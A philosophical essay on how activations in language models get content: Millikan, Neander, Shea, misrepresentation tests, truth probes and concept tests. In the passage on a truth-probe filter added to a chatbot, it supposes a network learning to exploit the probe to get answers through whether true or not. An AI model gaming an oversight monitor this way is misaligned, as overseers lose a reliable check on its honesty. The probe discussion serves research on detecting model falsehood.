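Millikan gets from function to content by looking at a sign's consumer, the part of a system that takes in the sign and acts on it. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and the other beavers dive for cover. Diving has helped beavers survive only when there was danger, so the slap stands for danger. In general, a sign's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to perform its function in the way that explained its past success. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same analysis to monkeys' alarm calls, where the hearers' behaviour determines what a call means.

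The beavers' slap could stand for danger even if most slaps were false alarms, because in this theory its meaning depends on the occasions when diving helped, however rare. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explain why the usual conditions would be a poor guide to what a sign stands for. A red face commonly results from sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment, so its usual causes don't single out one thing that it stands for.

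### The frog

A frog snaps at passing flies and at dark pellets that an experimenter throws past it. Certain cells in its visual system respond to both and trigger the snap. On Millikan's theory, the consumers of this signal are the systems that catch and digest the prey. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when the object was food, so the signal stands for frog food and misrepresents the pellet.

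Karen Neander looks instead at what the system producing the signal has the function of responding to. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* summarises her view, toads evolved perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because toads with such states caught more flies. The states therefore stand for small, dark, moving objects. A pellet is such an object, so the signal is accurate, and the toad is merely unlucky that the pellet isn't food. The signal would be wrong if, for example, random activity in the cells set it off when nothing was there.

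Baker and colleagues describe experiments that seem to favour Neander. Frogs attacked cardboard cutouts that shared only the general shape and movement of worms, which suggests that their visual system doesn't use other features of prey. But Millikan can accept this as an account of how the frog detects food. The content Neander assigns helps explain how the visual system works, while the content Millikan assigns helps explain why snapping usually benefits the frog. Baker and colleagues report that the debate continues, decades after experimenters found the part of the brain that controls the snap.

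The same choice arises for a network whose earlier layers set the state to plural whenever the subject ends in "s". Neander's approach implies that the state stands for a final "s" and is therefore right about "bus". Millikan's implies that the state stands for whatever made the later layers' response to it successful. A final "s" led to success only when the subject was plural, so on this approach the state stands for a plural subject and is wrong about "bus". If the earlier layers instead responded to all plural subjects and nothing else, the two approaches would agree about "bus".

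### What explained success in training

For a small network, we can calculate what its success depended on. Take the earlier network that computed 3n from the subject's number n (+1 for plural, −1 for singular), and replace the 3 with a weight w that training adjusts. Let y be +1 if the writer's next word was "are" and −1 if it was "is". The loss for one text is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−wny))

and one step of training changes the weight by

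Δw = η · ny · σ(−wny)

where η is the size of the step. Suppose w starts at 0 and the writers are rather careless, so that verb and subject agree in only 95% of the texts. Then ny is +1 in 95% of cases and −1 in the rest, which averages 0.9, and the first step increases w by 0.45η on average. The weight goes on rising until it reaches ln 19, or about 2.9, where the network is 95% confident of the verb.

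The weight grew because n usually matched the verb the writer chose. When a writer mistakenly wrote "The keys to the cabinet is", the plural value of n increased the loss, although the subject was plural. The singular value also increased the loss when a writer wrote "The key to the cabinets are". So for the last step of this network, a plural verb coming next explained success, and a plural subject helped only because it usually led to a plural verb.

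### Possible consumers in a transformer

In a transformer, the answer depends on which consumer we consider.

| Consumer | What it takes in | What explained its success in training | Content on Millikan's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in later layers | the activation at "keys" | "keys" was a plural noun | this noun is plural |
| Unembedding | the final activation at "cabinet" | the writer's next word was a plural verb | a plural verb comes next |
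| Human reader | the printed word "are" | not part of next-token training | none for the activation |
| Outside probe | a recorded activation | not part of next-token training | none for the network |

Later attention heads can use the activation at "keys" to help predict "are" and, further on, "they" or "them". The noun being plural explains success in all these cases, while no single upcoming word does. By the last layer at "cabinet", the state is used for something narrower, so it stands for something narrower. This would fit Lasri and colleagues' finding that BERT used different directions for number at the noun and at the verb.

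A state can stand for a word that hasn't appeared yet, even though the word can't have caused the state, because the two can share a cause. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* recounts an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A barometer can represent a coming storm because a fall in air pressure affects the barometer and also brings the storm. In the same way, the plural subject affects both the activation and the writer's choice of verb.

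A weight matrix can count as a consumer on both a loose and a strict definition. Baker and colleagues define a user loosely, as any process or entity that a representation feeds into and that performs the task in question, such as a whole animal, a brain area, or even a scientist. Millikan's theory is stricter, because the consumer needs a function of its own, and the producer and consumer must have developed to suit each other. A transformer's layers and unembedding meet this condition because training adjusted them together, but a human reader or an outside probe does not.

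### A probe built into the system

An ordinary probe can't give the network's states any content for the network, since the activations would be the same if nobody had built the probe. The probe's output can still stand for plural number, because the researcher designed it to indicate that.

The case changes if a company adds a truth probe to a running chatbot, with a filter that withholds any answer the probe scores as false. The activation then has a second consumer, whose function is to stop false answers. Baker and colleagues give a similar example, a login system that identifies people by their brain activity. The recorded pattern may have stood for something quite different in the brain, but the login system uses it as one person's signature. Likewise, a single activation could stand for falsehood in the combined system of network and filter, while to the network's later layers it stands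 for a sentence that people rarely write.

Installing the filter doesn't by itself give the network new content, because the weights stay the same. If the company keeps training the network with the filter in place, the earlier layers and the probe can adapt to each other, and the probe becomes a consumer in the same sense as the later layers. The content still depends on the reward. A network rewarded whenever an answer gets through may develop states whose function is to get answers through, whether or not the answers are true. Baker and colleagues describe a bird that pretends to be injured to lure a predator away from its young. The bird exploits the predator's representation of injured prey, and a network could exploit a probe's output in much the same way.

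### Text or the world

Grammatical number is a property of text, so a network trained only on text can easily have states whose function is to track it. It is harder to see how such a network could have states that stand for keys or cities.

Millière and Buckner contrast two positions on what a model's states stand for. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that next-token prediction gives these states functions that concern only text. In his view, the parts of a system get their functions from the function of the whole, and the function of a model like GPT-3 is to continue texts in likely ways. If it correctly answers that Richard I was king of England before John, Butlin thinks the most likely explanation is that it represents which sentences are common. Later use of the model as an encyclopedia can't determine what its states stand for, because that use didn't shape its weights.

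*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* replies that representing the world may be a good means of predicting text, as a model of physics would help to predict the words of a physics textbook. This is a fair point, since a means to an end can have a function of its own. The function of hearts is to pump blood, although natural selection favoured them only because pumping blood helped animals to reproduce. But where texts and facts disagree, training rewards matching the texts. If 60% of the texts that name a capital for Australia name Sydney, then without further clues a model minimises its loss by giving Sydney a probability of 60%. A model could still benefit from a state that tracks the real capital, if it combined that state with another that tracks how careful the writer is. Finding out whether a model does this requires examining its internal workings as well as its training objective.

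In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) put more weight on post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. People rate the model's answers, and training favours states that help produce highly rated answers. If the raters prefer accurate answers, these states can acquire the function of carrying information about the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that giving a network more kinds of data, through cameras or a body, would by itself make its states refer to things in the world. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. But like a language model, it would only be predicting data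 that people had generated through their own dealings with the world.

One objection is that raters reward what they believe, and their beliefs are sometimes false, so a chatbot's state could stand for a fact or for what raters think is a fact. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe a similar ambiguity in an imaginary network, SmartCredit. Its programmers trained it to reproduce the credit scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases, and it gives a customer named Lucie a score of 550. That score could stand for how creditworthy Lucie is or for the score an assessor would have given her.

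Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the raters' beliefs are usually true because the raters have checked the facts, so the facts help explain which answers earned a reward. But many writers of the original training text also checked their facts, so this reply would also support world-directed content before post-training. A better reason to treat post-training differently is that its designers can set accuracy as the standard. They can tell raters to mark down a common falsehood, and a rater who rewards it has made a mistake by that standard. In next-token training, the correct prediction is whatever the text says, even if it is false. The argument also has to be made separately for each state, because post-training may have left some states unchanged. It doesn't apply to Pythia-70M, which had no post-training of this kind.

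### Shea's task functions

Nicholas Shea's theory clarifies what the two sides disagree about. Shea defines a task function as an outcome that a system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and that has a suitable history. That history can be natural selection, learning from feedback, a contribution to the system's own survival, or deliberate design. A state then stands for the condition that most directly explains the system's success at the task, not one that explains it only through a correlation with some further condition.

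What a state stands for therefore depends on the task. If the task is to predict the writer's next word, a state in the last layer that favours "are" stands for an upcoming plural verb, as in the small network. If the task is to write grammatical English, the same state could stand for the plural subject, because a plural subject makes "are" correct. Similarly, for a question about Poland's capital, the task could be to predict what people write or to answer accurately.

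*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that mutations are random, while gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, changes them in a direction that lowers the loss. It argues that this difference doesn't matter because success and failure have a clear meaning in both processes. The two also differ in that natural selection preserves variants that have already succeeded, while gradient descent calculates which small change would have done better. Millikan's definition of a direct function requires earlier successes, so it fits natural selection more closely. Shea's category of learning from feedback fits training better.

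### Objections to content from history

Historical theories may leave content indeterminate, because a state's history can't separate conditions that always occurred together. Whenever a frog's snap succeeded, the object may have been a fly, a piece of food and a source of protein. For a network, "the subject is plural" and "the writer thinks the subject is plural" are almost as hard to separate. Millikan's theory still excludes many candidates. Under it, the content isn't "plural or 'bus'", for example, because treating "bus" as plural rarely improved a prediction.

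Researchers can also get better evidence about networks than about frogs, because they cannot examine or rerun the evolution of frogs. They can search the training text of an open model for cases where one of two conditions held without the other, then train a second network on text without those cases. If the second network develops the same state, those cases probably did not produce it in the first.

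Another objection comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" would have no evolutionary history and so, on a strict historical theory, no thoughts about anything. A downloaded copy of Pythia-70M inherits its functions from the original, but a file of random numbers that happened to match every weight would inherit none. On the same theory, its states would have no content, even though it would pass every probe and intervention that Pythia-70M passes.

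According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first but replies that he would acquire it by learning from feedback. The accidental network has fixed weights, so to acquire content it would need further training, or people who adopted it for some purpose. Such a coincidence will never happen in practice, but the case shows that, on these theories, nobody can determine what a network's states stand for from its activations and weights without also knowing how it was trained.

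Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that selection can't explain how a system first comes to have representations. Wu accepts that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation. But in Wu's view, a state has content only if a downstream consumer already uses it in an organised way, and the origin of that organisation is what needs explaining.

In the small network, we can describe the first use without mentioning content. At the start, w is 0 and nothing depends on n. After one step of training, w is about 0.45η and the output depends slightly on n. Wu would probably reply that this produces only a statistical encoding, a state that captures regularities in the data. A representation, Wu would say, requires later processing that is sensitive to what the state is about. That is a reason to require more than a single weight before calling something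 a representation. But Wu separates the question of how representation originates from the question of what determines a representation's content, and says that historical theories were designed for the second.

### Content without a history

Informational theories don't have to appeal to functions. On the strict version that Fred Dretske proposed in 1981, a state carries the information that a subject is plural only if the probability of a plural subject, given the state, is 1. A state that also responds to "bus" fails this test. Other versions require only that the state raise the probability, but then the disjunction problem returns. Suppose that 50% of subjects are plural, 1% are "bus", and the state takes its plural value for exactly these subjects. That value raises the probability of a plural subject by 48 points, from 50% to 98%. It raises the probability of "plural or 'bus'" by 49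 points, from 51% to 100%, so the contrived condition gets the larger increase. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Dretske tied content to the information a state carries at the end of a learning period, which makes content depend on history again.

Fodor tried to solve the problem without appealing to history. A cleverly painted mule can make someone think of a zebra, but only because zebras do. If zebras didn't cause the thought, painted mules wouldn't either, but zebras could still cause it if painted mules didn't, so the thought is about zebras. For the network, we would ask whether its response to "bus" depends on its response to plurals. If it really responds to a final "s", both responses depend on that, and the state stands for a final "s". This test gives the accidental duplicate the same contents as Pythia-70M, which many people will find more plausible. Researchers could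 try to apply the test by editing the weights to remove one response and checking whether the other survives, but there are many ways to remove a response, and they may give different results.

Interpretationists start from the behaviour of the whole system. Millière and Buckner describe the view that a language model has beliefs and intentions if attributing them best explains what it does, with no need for evidence about its mechanisms. Dennett's version ties such attributions to how well they predict behaviour. Suppose the description "the model takes the subject to be plural" correctly predicts the model's verbs, pronouns and answers to questions about the sentence. An interpretationist could accept that description as true even if no single activation, at "cabinet" or anywhere else, stands for a plural subject.

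## Testing whether the state can be wrong

A state that represents a plural subject is mistaken if it takes its plural value after a singular one. Theories of content have to allow for such mistakes, because a representation can be correct or incorrect, unlike an ordinary effect. For example, rain wets a pavement, but it isn't an error if a burst pipe wets the pavement instead.

A theory that relies on correlation alone leaves no room for error, because of the disjunction problem. In an example from Millière and Buckner, flies reliably cause a state in a frog's brain and bees sometimes cause it too. On such a theory, the state stands for "fly or bee", so it is correct even when a bee causes it. Most naturalistic theories use the state's function to set the standard for correctness. Buckner has proposed a forward-looking theory, on which a state stands for whatever the system's own error correction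 tends to make it a better indicator of. That theory is harder to apply to a network whose weights no longer change.

### Harding's corrective intervention

Harding's third criterion for representation is that an activation could in principle misrepresent the property in question. Harding includes it because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. Suppose BERT, after training to judge grammar, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation requires that BERT represents parts of speech and misrepresented this one. If its activations carried no information about parts of speech, they wouldn't represent the word's part of speech at all, even wrongly.

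To test the explanation, the researcher corrects the activation and looks at the output. Let q be the true label distribution, which here gives "noun" a probability of 1. An intervention a is a correction if, for every plausible probe g,

KL(q ‖ g(a(h))) < KL(q ‖ g(h))

so that all the probes move closer to the truth, while probes for other properties stay about the same. The activation misrepresented the word if the correction improves the output, in this case by raising the probability that BERT gives to "grammatical".

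Taken literally, this definition counts some correct activations as errors. In the small network with output 3n, a plural subject correctly gives n the value 1. Raising n to 1.1 moves the probe from 98.2% to 98.8% plural and raises the probability of "are" from 95.3% to 96.4%. Because this correction improves the output, the original activation would count as misrepresenting the subject, even though the probe and the verb were both already right. For a yes-or-no verdict, it helps to also require that the probe favoured the wrong label before the correction.

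### An agreement error, step by step

Millière and Buckner include this requirement when they apply the test to subject–verb agreement. Suppose a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The key to the cabinets". The researcher first checks whether a probe decodes the subject's number as plural. If so, the researcher changes the activation so that the probe decodes singular, leaves other information unchanged, and runs the remaining layers. If "is" then becomes more probable than "are", that is defeasible evidence that the model's state carried the wrong number and that this caused the wrong verb.

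Other outcomes would indicate different faults. If the probe already reads singular, the researcher can still push the activation further in the singular direction.

| Probe's first reading | Verb after the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| plural | "is" | The state was wrong and caused the error |
| plural | "are" | The later layers rely on something else here, or the probe misread the state |
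| singular | "are" | The error arose elsewhere, or the later layers don't read this state |
| singular | "is" | The state was right, but something else outweighed it |

Even the first outcome can mislead if the probe is at fault. Suppose the small network's activation is now (n, m), where n is still the subject's number and m goes up by 1 for each later plural noun and down by 1 for each later singular one. The output is 3n + 2m. After "The key to the cabinets", n is −1 and m is 1, so the output is −1 and the network correctly favours "is". After "The key to the cabinets in the halls", m is 2 and the output is +1, which gives "are" a probability of 73%. Both n and m are correct, since the subject is singular and two plural nouns follow it, but the last step gives the later nouns too much weight.

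Now suppose the researcher trained the probe only on phrases with one later noun, which always agreed with the subject. In those phrases n and m are equal, so the probe weights them equally and computes n + m. For the phrase about the halls, the sum is +1, which the probe classifies as plural. Moving the activation along the probe's direction until the sum is −2, its usual value for singular subjects, gives (−2.5, 0.5). The network's output falls to −6.5, and "is" now has a probability of over 99%. These are the results we would see if the network had misrepresented the subject, but the error was in the probe. A probe trained on phrases with disagreeing nouns would have relied on n and classified the subject as singular. Harding's control condition would also expose the problem, because the correction changed m from 2 to 0.5.

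A probe can also be right when the network is wrong. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares a probe to someone who forecasts share prices using tips from an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster does well by reversing the tips, so the forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice but contradict his views. Training likewise optimizes a probe to predict the label, regardless of what the network does with the activation.

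### Truth probes and negation

The same question arises when a probe for truth fails. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes for LLaMA 30b, a model from early 2023. The probes were nonlinear networks with three hidden layers. Levinstein and Herrmann trained them on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and almost none of the statements contained a negation. They then tested the probes on a subject left out of the training, first with ordinary statements and then with negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would get about 50% right.

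| Layer | Scientific facts (%) | Negated facts (%) | Negated facts, after more training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

The first set of probes scored 55.5%, 46.0% and 43.1% on negated statements about companies, so five of the six results were worse than guessing. The last column shows results for probes also trained on the ordinary versions of the facts and on 550 negated statements about companies.

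A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, so these probes weren't just ignoring it. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlated with truth in the original statements. The result shows that the probes failed, but not that LLaMA mistook the negated statements for true ones. Showing that would require evidence about how later layers used the activations.

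They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no truth labels. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and trains a probe p to minimise

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term of the loss is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. The probes achieved a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for ordinary statements and 0.035 for negated ones. The probe had learned to detect negation, which makes both terms small.

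Truth probes now do much better on negation, at least in some layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. On negated statements, their AUROC was near 0 in layers 4 to 10. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the order is always reversed. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. Levinstein and Herrmann tested only late layers, so part of the difference from their results may come from the choice of layers. In *Social Priors* (2026), a single direction in Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 1.0 both among ordinary statements and among negated ones. Across 15 models, such directions scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 statements not used to fit them.

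*Represented but misread* (2026) followed the change through training. It applied probes trained on simple statements to negated statements about geography, and measured how well they separated true from false with d′, which is 0 when there is no separation and negative when the probe scores false statements as truer than true ones. Before post-training, d′ was −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After the models were trained on example answers, it rose to +0.69 and +3.05. The models' own answers about negated statements also improved.

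The paper's explanation is that the direction in the untuned models encoded whether a city and a country belong together, and ignored the negation. After a statement like "Paris is not in France", the state would then have the value it usually has for true statements. That value is wrong if the state represents truth, but right if it represents whether the two places belong together, in which case the mistake is using it to answer a question about truth. A corrective intervention couldn't distinguish these readings, since both predict that changing the state would change the answer. The paper also didn't test whether the answers varied with the value along this direction from one statement to the next.

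### Four standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for judging whether a state is like a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy. The decoded values should mostly be right for statements that the model can be expected to know, because true beliefs are supposed to explain its success. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we first assume that the speaker is right about whether there are chairs in the room, and only later interpret what they say about monetary policy. The drawback of testing only settled questions is that truth there coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online.

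Coherence requires that the values fit together logically and stay the same when a statement is rephrased. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same value, and the method should also work for statements joined by "and". The negation results failed this standard. But coherence is not enough to identify truth either. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed also adds up to 1 with the probability that it is false or not commonly believed.

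Uniformity means that one way of decoding should work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a practical requirement. A model might track truth differently in each subject, but then researchers could not read its beliefs about a new one. The evidence on uniformity is mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B worked well on one another's data, but a probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on those five types. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists even though training on one kind of data may not find it.

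Results are weaker when the statements are a model's own answers. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, had three small models answer trivia questions, then added "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to predict whether the added word was correct. They balanced the cases so that the probe could not rely on the length or style of an answer. On two new sets of questions, nonlinear probes had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.74 and beat the linear probes in five of six comparisons. When such a probe correctly marks an answer as false, the model may have carried information about its error and given the answer anyway. With AUROCs this low, though, the probe's output for any single answer is weak evidence.

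The last standard is use, meaning that the state affects the output as a belief should. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who is going out in the rain, and a researcher moves its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, that is evidence of use. Use is harder to test for a belief than for grammatical number, because a belief's effect on the output depends on other factors, such as the system's goals. For example, a system set up to deceive people also does better with true beliefs, but it gives different answers than an honest one.

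Herrmann and Levinstein call Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes, since any state that represents truth could assign the wrong truth value to a statement. This is right once we know that the state represents truth, but their four standards may not establish that, because a state that represents common belief could do well on all of them. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need false statements that most people believe. A state that marks such a statement as true is mistaken if its function is to represent truth but correct if its function is to represent common belief, so the researcher still has to determine its function.

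### Whether representation requires possible error

In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman argues against including misrepresentation among the criteria for representation. Harding wants correct representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but Yetman gives counterexamples to both. Someone who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A driver whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do well by staying on them. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false, since nobody can know something untrue.

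The map examples are a good objection to Harding's test. If the driver never leaves the highways, correcting the side streets won't improve the journey, so the test would miss the map's errors. Similarly, a network could misrepresent a subject's number in a sentence where no later word depends on it. But the map examples only work if we can call a map accurate or inaccurate. They show that an error need not cause a failure, which is compatible with requiring that errors be possible. The point about knowledge is weaker, because Harding requires only that a state could misrepresent in principle, and the belief involved in knowledge is the kind of state that can be false.

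Yetman offers four conditions meant to be enough for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A state that takes its plural value for plural subjects and for "bus" could meet all four conditions for the feature "plural", and also for the feature "plural or 'bus'". We could then use the conditions to conclude that the state represents something, but not to determine whether the network made a mistake about the bus. Yetman deliberately leaves open what language models represent, so this limits what the conditions can be used for but isn't an inconsistency.

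In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) treats the possibility of error as a condition that any adequate theory of content must meet, rather than as a factor that, like information and use, helps determine what a state represents. Millière and Buckner agree, and treat the corrective intervention as a diagnostic to apply once a theory has specified what the state represents.

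This is the most convincing of the three positions. A theory that makes error impossible is mistaken, as the frog and the bee show, but the fact that a state can be wrong doesn't establish what it is about. A state that stands for a final "s" could also be wrong, if some disturbance activated it after "dog". Researchers therefore need to establish what a state is about before they can show that it is wrong. If correcting a state changes "are" to "is" after "The key to the cabinets in the halls", the researcher can attribute the error to a mistaken state about the subject only if there is independent evidence that the state was about the subject, and not about the cabinets and the halls.

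## What more a representation needs to be a concept

English speakers hear "right" and "light" as different words, so something in their brains must represent the difference between the opening sounds, and that representation is sometimes wrong. But many speakers have never thought about these sounds, and the representation may do nothing except help them recognise words, so many philosophers wouldn't call it a concept. Similarly, a state in Pythia-70M could represent whether a subject is plural, and occasionally misrepresent it, while contributing only to the choice between "are" and "is".

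### Five accounts of having a concept

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1982 that concepts must recombine freely, a requirement he called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that Anji loves Bryce and that Carla is tall can also think that Bryce loves Anji and that Anji is tall. The component of Pythia-70M that seemed to mark only plural nouns for human beings does not meet this constraint, because a thinker with the concept of plural could apply it to any noun they knew.

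According to Fodor's atomism, having a concept means having a mental symbol with the right link to something in the world. The thinker needs no particular beliefs, so someone could have the concept of a plural noun without knowing that such nouns take plural verbs. Inferential-role theorists deny this. Christopher Peacocke holds that a thinker has the concept "and" only if they find the inference from "A and B" to "A" compelling. Robert Brandom argues that a parrot trained to say "red" when it sees something red lacks the concept, unlike a person who makes the same report, because the parrot doesn't grasp that red things are coloured and aren't green.

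Ability views treat a concept as a set of skills, such as sorting things correctly and using the word for them properly, whatever inner state produces those skills. For Shea, concepts are representations used in general-purpose thinking, such as planning. Shea's 2024 book *Concepts at the Interface* adds that they connect this thinking to special-purpose systems for perception, movement and feeling. Shea (2022) points out that this often means running a simulation, not just retrieving a belief. For example, someone wondering whether a sofa will fit through a door may imagine turning it.

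| Account | A test for the concept of a plural noun |
|---|---|
| Evans | Does the same state work in combinations of nouns and predicates that the researcher didn't use to find it? |
| Fodor | Does the state respond to plural nouns, combine with other states and affect what the network does? |
| Peacocke, Brandom | If a researcher sets the state to plural, does the network draw the conclusions that follow, such as that "they" can replace the noun? |
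| Ability views | Can the network sort, explain and use plurals, whatever is inside it? |
| Shea | Does one state serve many unrelated tasks and draw on special-purpose systems? |

### Unit tests for concepts

Lovering and Pavlick's *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) turned Fodor's theory of concepts into tests that a computer can run. Fodor had listed five conditions: concepts are causes and effects in the mind, they apply to things in the world, they are parts of thoughts and of one another, many are learned, and different people can share them. Lovering and Pavlick left out learning, which they thought uncontroversial for networks, and made four tests from the rest.

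The experiment used pictures of simple shapes. Each picture had one of three layouts, one of three shapes, and clean or fuzzy edges, which gives 18 classes, each with an invented name. A "dax", for instance, had ovals in a horizontal layout with clean edges. Five image networks, three of them pretrained, turned the pictures into activations. Linear probes then predicted the class name from the activation, and further probes predicted the layout, shape and edges.

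One test was whether the right visual properties determined the name. In pairs of pictures that differed in a single property, the systems gave the right name about 98% of the time. When 99% of the training pictures in each class had the same colour, the pretrained networks still got 75% right on pictures that didn't follow that pattern, compared with 5.6% by chance.

Lovering and Pavlick next tested recombination. They trained a probe for layout on three classes that differed only in layout, such as ovals with clean edges in all three arrangements, then tested it on other shapes and edges. Accuracy was around 75% and rose when the probe had seen more combinations. They also removed the most prominent direction for one property. The probes could then usually no longer decode that property but could still decode the others.

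All five networks failed the last test, on causes. Without information about layout, a system should confuse a "blick" with a "slup", which differ only in layout, but still distinguish a "blick" from a "dax", which differ in shape. After Lovering and Pavlick tried to erase the layout information, the networks still predicted names with the right layout far more often than chance. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks might have a separate symbol for each combination of shape and layout, so that naming a dax doesn't depend on the symbol for "horizontal". They also acknowledge that the erasure may have failed, since they removed only one direction. Removing more damaged the information about every property.

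The failure is also weak evidence about the pretrained networks because no part of them had learned to name daxes, so a probe supplied the names. The test therefore compared two external decoders of the same activation, which may have used different directions. The tests also used only combinations in which order doesn't matter. "Horizontal and oval" is the same as "oval and horizontal", but Anji's loving Bryce is not the same as Bryce's loving Anji.

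### Recombination in language models

A network could distinguish such thoughts by combining each item's vector with one for its position, as in Zhang and McCoy's formula. The formula partly fits large language models' activations for simple sentences, but this fit doesn't show what the models do with that structure.

Context makes recombination harder to test. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, recorded the activations for about 1,000 words in 23 models. They compared a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept:", with prompts about matters such as the word's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. The shift for a word w in context c is

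shift(w, c) = r(w, c) − r(w, neutral)

where r is the activation. If a concept were a fixed vector and the context simply added another one, every word would shift in the same way. In fact the most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in the shifts.

This is a problem for a strict reading of Fodor. He and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that we can infer "turtles are slower than Ferraris" from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" only if both occurrences of "rabbits" count as the same symbol, rather than similar ones. But two different activations could still count as the same symbol if later layers treat them alike. The shifts are also systematic, since Hu and colleagues used the relations among shifts in one model to predict the shifts of new words in another. Evans's constraint is easier to meet here because it limits which thoughts a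 thinker can have without restricting the vehicles that carry them.

### One state, many tasks

The best recent evidence on inference and general use comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Global workspace theory holds that the human brain makes a small part of its information widely available for reasoning and speech, while specialised processes handle the rest. The researchers looked for something similar in Claude models. For each layer they computed how a small change in the activation h affects the final activation, and averaged this over positions and 1,000 texts:

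J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying J by the unembedding gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to write "spider" now or later.

They then gave the model the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" became active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the text nor the answer. The researchers measured how far the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two values, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the appropriate new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

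Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did, so the model seems to have used the animal to work out the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction already contained some of the "8" direction. An inferential-role theory requires inferences of this kind, though it would require many more about spiders than this one.

To find out whether one state serves several tasks, the researchers made the same swap in prompts with different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China. They tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept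 was only weakly present along its direction, so either the model used some other state or this method missed the state it used.

Some tasks don't depend on these directions. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the passage.

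The result was similar for grammar. When the model had to predict the next word of a passage, it correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" wasn't among the most active directions anywhere in the passage. When it had to name the next word's part of speech, "adjective" was among them at three positions. So a model can use a grammatical property to write correctly without making it available in the form it uses for reports and reasoning. A probe for plural number could pass every test on verb agreement and still have found only a state used for agreement, which on Shea's view wouldn't be the concept.

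### Connections to special-purpose systems

On Shea's account, a concept must also connect to special-purpose systems. In *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on Shea's book, Sarah Fisher argues that language models fail this requirement because they process only linguistic form and lack the experiential systems that human concepts interact with. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea calls this a challenging question and gives sensorimotor representations and a cognitive map of space as examples of what models seem to lack.

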